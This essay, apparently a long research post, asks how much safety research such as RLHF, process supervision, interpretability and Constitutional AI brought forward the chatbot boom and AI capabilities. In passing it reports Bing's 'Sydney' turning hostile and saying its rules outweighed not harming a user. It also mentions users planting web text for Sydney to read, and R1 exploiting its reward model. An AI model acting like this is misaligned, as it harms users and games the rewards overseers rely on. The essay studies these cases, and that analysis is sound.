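Later evidence shows how much fine-tuning on good examples can achieve. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a Meta model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took most of these from online forums and how-to articles and wrote many of the others themselves. Crowd workers compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF and released just before ChatGPT. The workers rated the fine-tuned model's answer as equal or better 65% of the time. Adding 30 sample conversations greatly improved the model's ability to hold a dialogue. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model learns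 almost everything it knows in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style.

If that is right, a company could have built a good chatbot without RLHF, but LIMA is weaker evidence for this than the 65% suggests. The two models started from different base models, so the test does not isolate the effect of the training method. LIMA also came after ChatGPT, when researchers already knew what a popular AI assistant sounded like and could imitate it in their examples, so it shows that imitation can reproduce the style once somebody has found it. LIMA also gave unsafe answers to four of ten prompts with malicious intent, although only 13 of its training examples dealt with such requests.

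### The disagreement between Christiano and Habryka

When Christiano defended RLHF research in January 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He therefore gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT's success and much of the blame for the race that followed.

Christiano replied that a chatbot trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. On this view, ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, anyone could try it easily, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. The base model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, so RLHF was far from the only difference.

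The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2022. The company trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was better, but only modestly. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two, such as the training data. It also trained the older model partly on answers from earlier models that contractors had given full marks. Because human ratings helped train both models, the comparison shows what reinforcement learning added to the ratings, but not how a chatbot would have turned out without them.

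Others in the discussion disagreed about how much the interface mattered. One thought a journalist or investor would have been just as excited by a chatbot built with cruder methods. Another had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found the results unimpressive, and noticed on ChatGPT's first day that it was much better at dialogue. This suggests that the model had improved as well as the interface. But it doesn't show that RLHF was the cause, because ChatGPT also had specific training for dialogue and seemed to keep track of longer conversations.

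Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things. Habryka's better argument is that preventing this through supervised training on written examples would have taken much more work than with RLHF. Christiano answered that written examples give developers finer control over what a model does, though they work less well overall, and that the main problem with earlier chatbots was their weak base models.

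### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and it soon became better known by its internal name, Sydney. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected some of its hostile conversations in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* and judged them worse than anything users had tricked ChatGPT into producing. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #1* reprints one exchange in which Sydney told a user who had published its instructions that its rules mattered more than not harming that user.

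The writer Gwern Branwen suggested in the discussion of Hubinger's post that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. In his account, OpenAI had given Microsoft an early version of GPT-4 but not its RLHF data or software, and Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned the model on sample dialogues to release it before Google's chatbot. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was an early GPT-4.

The claim about RLHF is an inference. A Microsoft manager described the chatbot's safety work at length without mentioning anything like RLHF. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to avoid bizarre answers. Sydney also repeated itself and got steadily worse in long arguments, as models that only imitate examples often do. Such a model has seen few examples of how to recover from its own bad answer, so one hostile reply makes another more likely. In RLHF,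 the model produces its own answers and loses reward for bad ones. Willison found that Branwen's account matched some of his own suspicions but called it speculation, and the part about RLHF still seems speculative.

Habryka saw Sydney as a test of Christiano's claim. Microsoft, a rich company, had apparently used the next best method after RLHF. Habryka thought the product behaved too badly to be commercially viable and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

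One reply was that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Even without RLHF, text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Sydney also had a newer base model than ChatGPT and could search the web, where it found articles and posts about its own behaviour. Users planted text there for it to read.

If Sydney was trained without RLHF, it shows that such a chatbot can go badly wrong, but not that one carefully trained with supervised learning would have. It is still some evidence for Habryka's view, because without RLHF, companies in a hurry would have released products with whatever supervised training they had time for, and some of those might have behaved like Sydney.

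### Rare failures and average scores

Sydney also exposed a weakness in the evidence for Christiano's view. Tests like Zhou and colleagues' measure how good a typical answer is, but a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers. Suppose one chatbot says something appalling in one conversation in 1,000 and another does so in one in 100,000. A test with 300 prompts has a 74% chance of finding no such failure in the first chatbot, so the two could easily look equally safe. With ten million conversations a day, the first would say something appalling in 10,000 of them and the second in 100. Developers also learn little from ordinary test prompts about how a chatbot will respond to users who set out to provoke it.

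If RLHF mostly prevents rare failures, it could add little to a model's average score and still determine whether a company is willing to release it. How well it prevents those failures depends on what the raters reward. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first when they supplied its training data, and the model obeyed harmful requests too. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. On prompts likely to produce toxic text, the least toxic model OpenAI tested was the one trained only with supervised fine-tuning, although people liked its answers least.

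Christiano is probably right that a well-made supervised chatbot would have impressed the public. Most of what amazed people in 2022 was the base model's ability, which they could suddenly use through a free and simple product. But RLHF clearly made the answers better, and it may have made the chatbot much safer to release. That added safety would have mattered a great deal to a cautious company, but less to OpenAI if it was willing to launch an imperfect product as an experiment. How much time RLHF research saved also depends on how close rival chatbots were.

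### What developers did next

Developers kept the reinforcement-learning stage. By the time of the LIMA tests in April 2023, OpenAI had used RLHF for GPT-4, and Anthropic had trained Claude with a variant that uses feedback from an AI system instead of people. Crowd workers preferred GPT-4's answer over LIMA's 57% of the time and Claude's over LIMA's 54% of the time, but the base models again differed.

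This persistence suggests that RLHF is useful, though the benefit may not be large. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Even with the contractors' wages included, a modest improvement would have justified the expense.

Carefully chosen examples are also still used, and the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches LIMA's approach. The large gains in reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 came mainly from automatic checks rather than human ratings, though DeepSeek also used preference-based reward models for open-ended requests. RLHF gave laboratories practice in applying reinforcement learning to language models, but its success with ChatGPT is not evidence that human ratings produced these later advances.

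## Did RLHF research bring the chatbot boom forward, and by how much?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, at least five other teams had a working chatbot, and two of these had been open to the public for months. If one of those teams would soon have started the boom without safety researchers' work on RLHF, that work brought it forward only a little. The effect was larger if the rivals were further behind than they looked, or had learned RLHF from the same researchers.

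### The chatbots of 2022

| Chatbot | What outsiders had seen by November 2022 | How its makers used human judgements | Links to safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA | A paper in January, a small trial from August | Ratings taught the model to filter its own answers | No close ones |
| Anthropic's assistant | A paper in April | RLHF | Its makers were safety researchers, many of them from OpenAI |
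| Meta's BlenderBot 3 | A free website for American users from August | Mostly supervised training, with some use of feedback | No close ones |
| Character.AI | A public test version from September | Not disclosed | No close ones; its founders came from Google |
| DeepMind's Sparrow | A paper in September | RLHF, with raters also looking for broken rules | Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, was a senior member of the team |

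Google had worked on chat the longest. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that a lot of people had been thinking about chat, and named Google's LaMDA and its earlier Meena. Crowd workers rated LaMDA's answers for qualities such as good sense and safety, and Google trained the model to predict those ratings so that it could write several answers and discard the poor ones. That gave Google some of the benefit of RLHF without reinforcement learning. But Schulman thought Google's chatbots were better suited to fun, such as playing a character, than to practical work, such as reorganising a program. Google also feared that a chatbot that made things up would hurt its reputation, and let only small groups try LaMDA.

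Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google and founded Character.AI, where users talk to invented or famous characters. So a chatbot business could start without help from safety researchers, though its product was for entertainment.

ChatGPT evidently needed more than free, easy access to cause so much excitement, though another participant in the 2023 dispute suggested that this was the main reason. Meta's BlenderBot 3 was also free, and anyone in the United States could talk to it on a website nearly four months before ChatGPT appeared. It had 175 billion parameters and could search the web, yet it attracted attention mainly for false and offensive remarks. This doesn't show that RLHF made the difference, because Meta built BlenderBot 3 on OPT-175B, its replication of the 2020 GPT-3, while OpenAI built ChatGPT on the much stronger GPT-3.5.

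Anthropic and DeepMind also used RLHF, but neither came to it independently. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in late 2020, and Irving, by then at DeepMind, had led the OpenAI team that first got RLHF to work on language models. Habryka argued in 2023 that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because its staff were largely the same people. He gave the interval as a year and a half, but it was actually two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind's Sparrow is an exception, but a weak one because of Irving's role. Chatbots in general were highly replaceable in 2022, but those trained with RLHF came from a small circle of people who had worked together.

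### Anthropic's decision to wait

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in early 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Dario Amodei has since said the company feared starting an arms race. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he called the decision "very commercially expensive" and thought the world had probably gained a few months.

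*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discusses the decision. One of its writers, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The paper is about costly signals, which are promises or threats that are believable because the sender would lose something by going back on them. It classes Anthropic's delay as an instalment cost, meaning one that falls due later instead of at once. The paper argues that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. This is a reasonable argument about Anthropic's sincerity, but it doesn't show whether the delay slowed anyone else down.

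The decision is also a partial test of replaceability, because a company held back a good chatbot and a substitute arrived within the year. One company's chatbot could therefore be replaced fairly quickly, as defenders of capability side effects would expect.

But OpenAI's chatbot relied on the same RLHF research as Anthropic's, so the test can't show how long the world would have waited for a chatbot without that research. OpenAI also didn't choose its release date independently. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

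GPT-4 appeared on 14 March 2023, so on this account the rumours brought ChatGPT's release forward by up to 104 days. The sources are anonymous, and OpenAI had considered the March date but not committed to it. Still, the account fits an earlier guess in an online discussion that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, though the writer gave this only about 30% confidence. Anthropic had kept Claude off the market, but on this account rumours of it were enough to make OpenAI act sooner.

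Anthropic may still have delayed the boom overall, if it would otherwise have released Claude in the summer. A critic of Anthropic compared events with a world where the company never existed, and guessed that it had already brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. Someone replied that transformative AI would not arrive earlier by the same amount, since research on larger models would have continued whether or not the public could use ChatGPT.

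### What OpenAI had ready

Several claims from the 2023 dispute can be checked against Schulman's account to Patel. GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022. Schulman had already worked on WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser, and it was clear to the team that the next version should hold a conversation. They worked on the chat assistant for most of the year and let friends and family use it. GPT-4 finished training in August, and its first instruction-following versions were so good that people at OpenAI forgot about chat for a while.

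GPT-4 existed before the boom began, so the money that ChatGPT attracted could have sped up only the models after it. Christiano had argued that by the time of GPT-4 at the latest, the public would notice how good language models had become, and his argument is more convincing given that GPT-4 was already finished. But OpenAI's managers had the product that started the boom and were in no great hurry to release it, which supports Habryka's belief that chance matters a good deal.

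Christiano had also claimed that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Schulman mostly agreed when Patel asked whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. He said they could have made something "decently close" if GPT-3.5 had been available there, but not in a single round of training on answers written by people. Even excellent human writing is hard for a model to fit perfectly, because it may differ from what the model would produce. Developers would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, which is somewhat like reinforcement learning. Schulman thought this substitute for RLHF could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT, though the extra work would have been "non-trivial".

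Christiano thought Schulman's team would have built ChatGPT or something equally good without the earlier RLHF research, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Schulman confirms that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him and that he changed his own and his team's work only after GPT-3. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. The interview does not settle what Schulman would have done.

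TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a second-hand summary of a later interview, reports a stronger claim from Schulman, that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, nobody used the opportunity for about three years, which hardly suggests that others were about to seize it. But a team in 2018 would have needed to know much of what the field learned afterwards, so this is weak evidence about how soon anyone would have done it.

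### What the estimates measure

| Who estimated it | What the estimate covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own part in RLHF and early language-model training at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Progress a few tenths of a percent faster; perhaps a few days |
| Christiano | 2–5% more investment in AI for a single year | Less than 1 week |
| Christiano | 2–5% more total investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
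| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on investment | Equivalent to about $10 billion |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on the date of advanced AI | Nearer 8–16 weeks |
| A critic of Anthropic | The company's existence | 3–5 months |

None of these figures covers RLHF research as a whole. Christiano's first estimate is for one person's work, including language model work other than RLHF, and his last is for a product launch. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would come to 4–8 weeks.

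The two halves of Christiano's first estimate are consistent with each other. If progress was 0.3% faster for three years,

0.003 × 3 × 365 ≈ 3.3 days

According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and 0.5% of those four years would be about a week. This confirms the conversion from a percentage to time but not the 0.3%, which Christiano called a wild guess. He reached it partly by ranking himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. The time saved may also have shrunk since then, because the field now does the same work faster.

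### Why the ChatGPT estimates differ

The $10 billion caused less disagreement than it first seemed to. Christiano initially called it unreasonable, having in mind the money going to OpenAI and the company's valuation. Habryka meant all spending on AI in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google, which he put at $200–500 billion. His reasoning was that this total might vary by half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depends on how products do:

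$200 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50 billion

$500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $125 billion

ChatGPT would then need to account for 8–20% of the part that depends on products. Habryka found this plausible because ChatGPT was the most successful AI product yet. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2–5% once he understood the definition.

Christiano had also objected that if every important event in AI had an effect this large, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in spending. He later supplied the answer himself. Independent effects partly cancel, so their squares add up, not their sizes. A hundred events that each move spending up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of

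√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

and one of them can be worth $10 billion without crowding out the rest.

The remaining difference was in how they converted dollars to weeks. The midpoints of the two ranges, 2.5 and 12 weeks, differ by a factor of nearly five. Habryka thought that much of the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed directly at advanced AI, while ordinary AI spending goes largely to applications, and he guessed that this made the ChatGPT money three to five times as effective. Multiplying Christiano's 1–4 weeks by three to five gives 3–20 weeks, so this could explain nearly the whole gap. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference by setting off a race, and he expected the extra investment to last.

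Christiano wanted to know how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and how far, instead of treating all of them as new. With the March 2023 plan, this can be worked out roughly. Suppose that ChatGPT raised investment by 3.5%, that the same increase would otherwise have come 15 weeks later, and that progress is proportional to investment:

15 weeks × 0.035 ≈ 0.5 weeks

Advanced AI then arrives less than four days early, or about two weeks early if the money is four times as effective as other spending. If the release merely moved investment by 15 weeks, Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT is too high in both cases, while Christiano's is too high only if the money was no more effective than other spending.

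The calculation is too simple if later spending depends on when the excitement began. The defender who answered Anthropic's critic described two extreme cases and guessed that the truth lay between them. In one, investors respond to how capable the best public systems are, so ChatGPT's release date mattered little because GPT-4 would have impressed them just as much in March. In the other, investors are already as excited as they can be, and spending is limited only by the time it takes to raise money and bring in people. An earlier start then makes the whole later rise in spending happen 15 weeks earlier. If that spending pays for half of all progress by the time advanced AI arrives, the arrival comes seven and a half weeks earlier, which is close to Habryka's figure.

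Both men thought the number of companies in the race might matter more than the date. Habryka considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading AI laboratories and expected regulation to be much harder if both were racing. Another participant thought large companies might welcome rules that they could afford and smaller competitors couldn't. Mistral, xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which later built prominent models, were all founded in 2023. This fits Habryka's fear, although GPT-4 might have drawn in the same founders a few months later. Zhipu AI and MiniMax existed before ChatGPT.

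### Investment after 2022

Stanford University's AI Index put worldwide corporate investment in AI at $189 billion in 2023, about a fifth less than in 2022. That figure excludes most internal spending by large technology companies, so Habryka's range for the total was reasonable. Private investment in generative AI, the branch that includes chatbots, rose roughly eightfold to $25 billion. An effect of $10 billion is therefore believable, even though overall corporate investment fell. But ChatGPT did not cause all of the rise. Microsoft made a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly of $10 billion, and the two companies had been discussing more funding before ChatGPT came out.

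Spending on data centres rose later. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and about the same in 2023, then well over $200 billion in 2024. The delay may have come about because companies were responding to GPT-4 and its successors, as Christiano's view would suggest. It could equally have come about because large construction projects take a year or more to get going, in which case an earlier start would have brought all the later spending forward.

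By June 2026 OpenAI was seeking a stock-market valuation of around $1 trillion, according to Daily Sabah. A boom this large suggests that the 2–5% in the 2023 estimates describes only its first year. Christiano's estimate of 1–4 weeks is too low if ChatGPT's timing also determined when the later money arrived, but the later boom is no reason to raise it if better models would have attracted that money on the same dates anyway.

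Some early evidence supported Habryka. Analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, the fastest growth they could recall for a consumer internet application, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. But rapid growth shows how large the unmet demand was, and a rival's chatbot might have met it a few months later.

### Has Christiano changed his mind?

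Christiano has become much more worried about AI. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. At the lectures, he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called RLHF a temporary band-aid, because it rewards a system for high scores rather than for helping people. That month Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.

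These remarks are about how dangerous AI is and how well RLHF controls it. Field's account of the lectures contains no new estimate of how much RLHF research sped up AI, so it gives no reason to think Christiano has revised the old ones. When he defended the research in 2023, he already expected simple versions of RLHF to run into difficulties and perhaps fail completely, so his criticism of it is not a reversal.

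His new forecast does affect how to read the old figures. If superintelligence is a year or two away, it will arrive while the spending boom that followed ChatGPT is still growing. Other limits on progress would then have little time to offset an early start, so more of the 15 weeks could carry through to the date superintelligence arrives.

### How much of this was due to RLHF research?

To estimate the effect of the research itself, one has to guess when the boom would have begun without it. OpenAI might have trained a chatbot by repeated supervised fine-tuning and launched it with GPT-4, 15 weeks after the actual date of ChatGPT. Or the extra work, together with the risk of a public embarrassment like Microsoft's Sydney, might have held companies back for a year. The basic estimate from the first section then gives the following shifts in the date of advanced AI:

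| Share of progress that depends on the boom | Boom 15 weeks later without RLHF | Boom a year later without RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5%, from an extra $10 billion or so | 4 days | 13 days |
| 14%, if that money is four times as effective | 15 days | 7 weeks |
| 50%, if the later spending depends on the boom's date | 7.5 weeks | 6 months |

Schulman's testimony and the number of teams working on chat make a delay of some months more likely than one of a full year. The failure of BlenderBot 3 and the lack of independent RLHF teams are reasons not to assume the shortest delay. The most defensible range seems to be several days to two months. The range is wide mostly because it is uncertain how investors behave, and better knowledge of RLHF would not reduce that uncertainty.

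Christiano thinks a better argument that safety researchers did harm is that some of them helped train the language models themselves. The comparison with BlenderBot 3 supports him, since the quality of the base model seems to have mattered more to ChatGPT's reception than free access did. He also found one criticism of the early RLHF work fairly persuasive, namely that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that worked with smaller models. He had expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, to start working on fairly small versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about a factor of 100 in size, and most of the follow-up work didn't do well on GPT-3.

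## Which other safety research is said to have advanced capabilities?

Critics of safety research also point to work on supervising reasoning step by step, interpretability, and using AI systems as judges. Some think safety researchers sped up AI more by joining the companies that build it than through their papers. In each case, a critic needs evidence connecting the safety work to a later advance and a reason to think developers would have taken longer without it.

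### Process supervision and reasoning models

A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, for instance if two mistakes cancel out. Developers who check only the final answer (outcome supervision) reward that reasoning too. Developers who use process supervision instead give feedback on each step. Safety researchers liked this because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model judged only by results may learn to get them in ways nobody wants.

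Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two methods at OpenAI. Contractors labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions by a version of GPT-4, marking each step as positive, negative or neutral. The team trained a reward model to predict the labels, then scored new solutions by the probability that every step was right:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps that each have a 95% chance of being right give a score of 0.60. If one of them has only a 10% chance, the score falls to 0.06.

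Lightman and colleagues tested each reward model by having GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and checking whether the highest-scoring one was correct. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions to each, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 73% of the time. The one trained on final answers did so 64% of the time, and taking the most common answer worked 61% of the time. Developers often expect to give up some performance for safety, which is known as an alignment tax. The team called their result a negative alignment tax because the method they considered safer also worked better, and they hoped this would encourage companies to adopt it.

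The main link to reasoning models is through staff. Lightman later worked on o1, and his co-authors on the paper include OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it rewarded the individual steps of o1's reasoning. Lightman's account of the specialised mathematics systems that preceded o1 suggests that o1's method overtook this line of work, though it may have borrowed from it.

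DeepSeek's experience is the best evidence against a large contribution from step-level rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company tried them and ran into three problems. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Checking whether a step is right is also difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human ones are expensive. And a model trained against a reward model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek instead trained its model successfully by rewarding final answers.

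DeepSeek adds that its failure doesn't prove that step-level rewards can't work. The two sets of results are compatible, because Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions. DeepSeek had trouble with reinforcement learning on the model that writes the solutions, a step Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out.

DeepSeek also tried its recipe on a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, the month before o1, so the model can't have learned from o1's answers. With this training, it scored 22% on the AIME, compared with 8% for the version Alibaba had fine-tuned. A developer who had never heard of process supervision could therefore have found that rewarding final answers worked, at least by mid-2024.

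Reasoning models improved capabilities enough that even a small contribution to them would matter. Epoch AI estimates that on several mathematics and science benchmarks, reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute, though the estimate is very uncertain. If there is a 10% chance that process supervision brought reasoning models forward by three months, the expected speedup is nine days.

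The work by Lightman's team on process supervision also had a substitute. Six months earlier, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had compared the two methods on grade-school mathematics. They found that both gave about equally accurate final answers, but that process supervision needed less data. As with RLHF, the substitute was not fully independent of safety research, since Geoffrey Irving was on the DeepMind team.

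The clearest link between the OpenAI paper and R1 is a set of 500 competition problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside to evaluate their models. DeepSeek used the same problems to evaluate R1, which solved 97% of them, but any other set of hard problems would have served the purpose. Step-level rewards may still become more important. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes efforts to label steps automatically, check them with formal verification tools, and apply the method to AI agents.

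### Induction heads and cheaper alternatives to attention

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network produces its output. In 2022 a team at Anthropic described induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. If a story has mentioned "Inspector Marlow", such a circuit lets a model predict "Marlow" when "Inspector" appears again. The team argued that these circuits account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from the examples in its prompt.

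Transformers do this with attention, which compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State-space models are cheaper. They carry a summary of fixed size, called the state, and update it with each word:

new state = A × old state + B × new word

In 2022 these models were worse than Transformers at predicting text. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave two existing designs a short artificial task based on what induction heads do. The designs got 36% and 7% right, compared with 100% for attention and 5% for guessing. The team concluded that state-space models were bad at recalling earlier words and comparing words with each other, so it designed a new layer, H3, to do both. H3 also got 100%.

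The team then trained small models on ordinary text. The table gives their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A Transformer of the same size scored 20.6.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | Not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap to the Transformer. But adding two attention layers to the older Gated State Spaces design brought it within 0.2 of the equivalent H3 model. Attention layers can presumably do the copying, so a layer built for copying adds little to a model that already has a couple of attention layers. This matters because nearly all the versions that developers later adopted keep some attention.

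The link is unusually well documented. Fu and colleagues cite Anthropic's work and write that the artificial tasks motivated their design. But they also had a substitute, a second task in which a model has to remember which number goes with which letter. They credit that task to a 2016 paper on neural networks' short-term memory. The older designs got 78% and 86% right on it, so it would have shown the same weakness, but less clearly.

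A year later Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let the rule for updating the state depend on the current word, so that a model can store important words and skip the rest. They write that the intuition came from induction heads and from a variant of an older copying task. They also report that earlier designs had included limited versions of the idea. Its computational demands had held it back, and they reduced these with an algorithm suited to the way graphics chips move data. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) traces software of this kind back to H3, whose developers had written a fast routine for state-space models. So part of H3's contribution to Mamba was engineering that did not come from interpretability.

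Hybrids, which combine a few attention layers with many that need less computation, are now common among open-weight models. Raschka lists 15 models that mix attention with linear attention, a close relative of state-space models, and another seven with Mamba-type or similar recurrent layers. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 use three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. IBM's Granite 4.0 uses nine Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, according to *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), which describes the long-context benefits of such hybrids as mainly computational. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* says the trend seems to be catching on everywhere at once. However, Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* mentions a team that found linear attention inaccurate at reasoning and in longer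 conversations.

In an early online discussion of H3, an interpretability researcher wrote that no capability advance credited to interpretability had survived at larger scale. That claim is no longer safe for this family of designs, which now includes the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. But interpretability deserves only a small part of the credit. Linear attention dates from 2020, before anyone had described induction heads, and Fu and colleagues drew on it. Companies also had an obvious reason to look for an alternative to attention that used less compute. Without Anthropic's paper, researchers would probably have taken somewhat longer to work out what state-space models lacked, and would then have built something similar.

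### Constitutional AI and model-generated feedback

In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that uses a model to do much of the slow and expensive work of judging answers. First, the model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers against written principles, and rewrites them. Developers fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers using similar principles, and developers train a reward model on its choices. Anthropic used the model's comparisons for harmlessness but still relied on people to rate helpfulness.

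Other developers have extended the method to helpfulness, where it affects a product's usefulness more directly. DeepSeek says in its technical report on V3 that it used the Constitutional AI approach, with V3 as the judge. For R1, DeepSeek built on that pipeline by having V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and keeping the pairs where one answer was clearly better. This produced 66,000 pairs for training a reward model, based on at least 264,000 judgements that DeepSeek did not have to pay contractors to make.

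DeepSeek added these rewards in R1's last stage of training. That stage barely changed R1's scores in mathematics and programming, but raised its scores by about 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard, two tests meant to predict how much people will like its answers. The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because an AI system also marks ArenaHard, and DeepSeek had used that test's prompt format to create its training pairs, so R1 had in effect been trained for the test. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 training steps, because R1 began to exploit them when it trained for longer.

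So the link is explicit, and the method has been useful, but someone else could easily have developed it. Two months before Anthropic's paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI had used a large reward model in place of human raters to study how language models exploit such rewards. In March 2023 OpenAI reported using GPT-4 to check answers against written rules during GPT-4's own safety training. Once a model can compare two answers about as well as a contractor, any company that spends heavily on contractors has a reason to try the method, and trying it costs little.

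Chain-of-thought prompting also took little effort to try, and developers may have neglected it for more than a year. But its usefulness was easy to overlook, whereas developers saw the cost of human ratings in every budget. A delay of a few months seems more likely than one of years. Both OpenAI examples, though, came out of work on safety problems. Without safety research of this kind, companies would have had to wait for someone with a purely commercial motive to do the same work, and it is harder to say how long that would have taken.

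### Safety researchers in the companies

Christiano considers the part that safety researchers played in training language models a stronger objection than RLHF. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei were among his co-authors on the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences. Three years later, Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper and Amodei the last. Both then left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and both co-authored its paper on induction heads. Shane Legg, another co-author of the 2017 paper, had co-founded DeepMind.

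Concern about AI risk also helped create the AI companies. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author and one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence, had helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been giving him too much credit, or teasing him, since Yudkowsky wants such companies to stop. But Altman was in a position to know how OpenAI started.

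It is much harder to establish what would have happened otherwise. A 2025 online essay describes an imaginary world in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom, Altman or DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. Google, Microsoft and Chinese laboratories develop language models as dull business software. Nobody tries to build general intelligence, so investment starts late, and models reach the training compute of GPT-3.5 only in 2025, about three years later than in reality. Companies then notice that larger models work better, and progress is very fast because chips have improved in the meantime. By 2028 the imaginary world has nearly caught up with the real one, but has done almost no safety research.

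The essay's writer accepts that a story isn't evidence. This story also has the Dutch company ASML conveniently license its chip-making technology to several other firms during the pandemic, which lets chip production expand quickly once demand arrives. Without the licences, the late start would have caused a longer delay. Spending on AI also pays for the development of better AI chips, so a world that spent less on AI might not have had such good chips ready.

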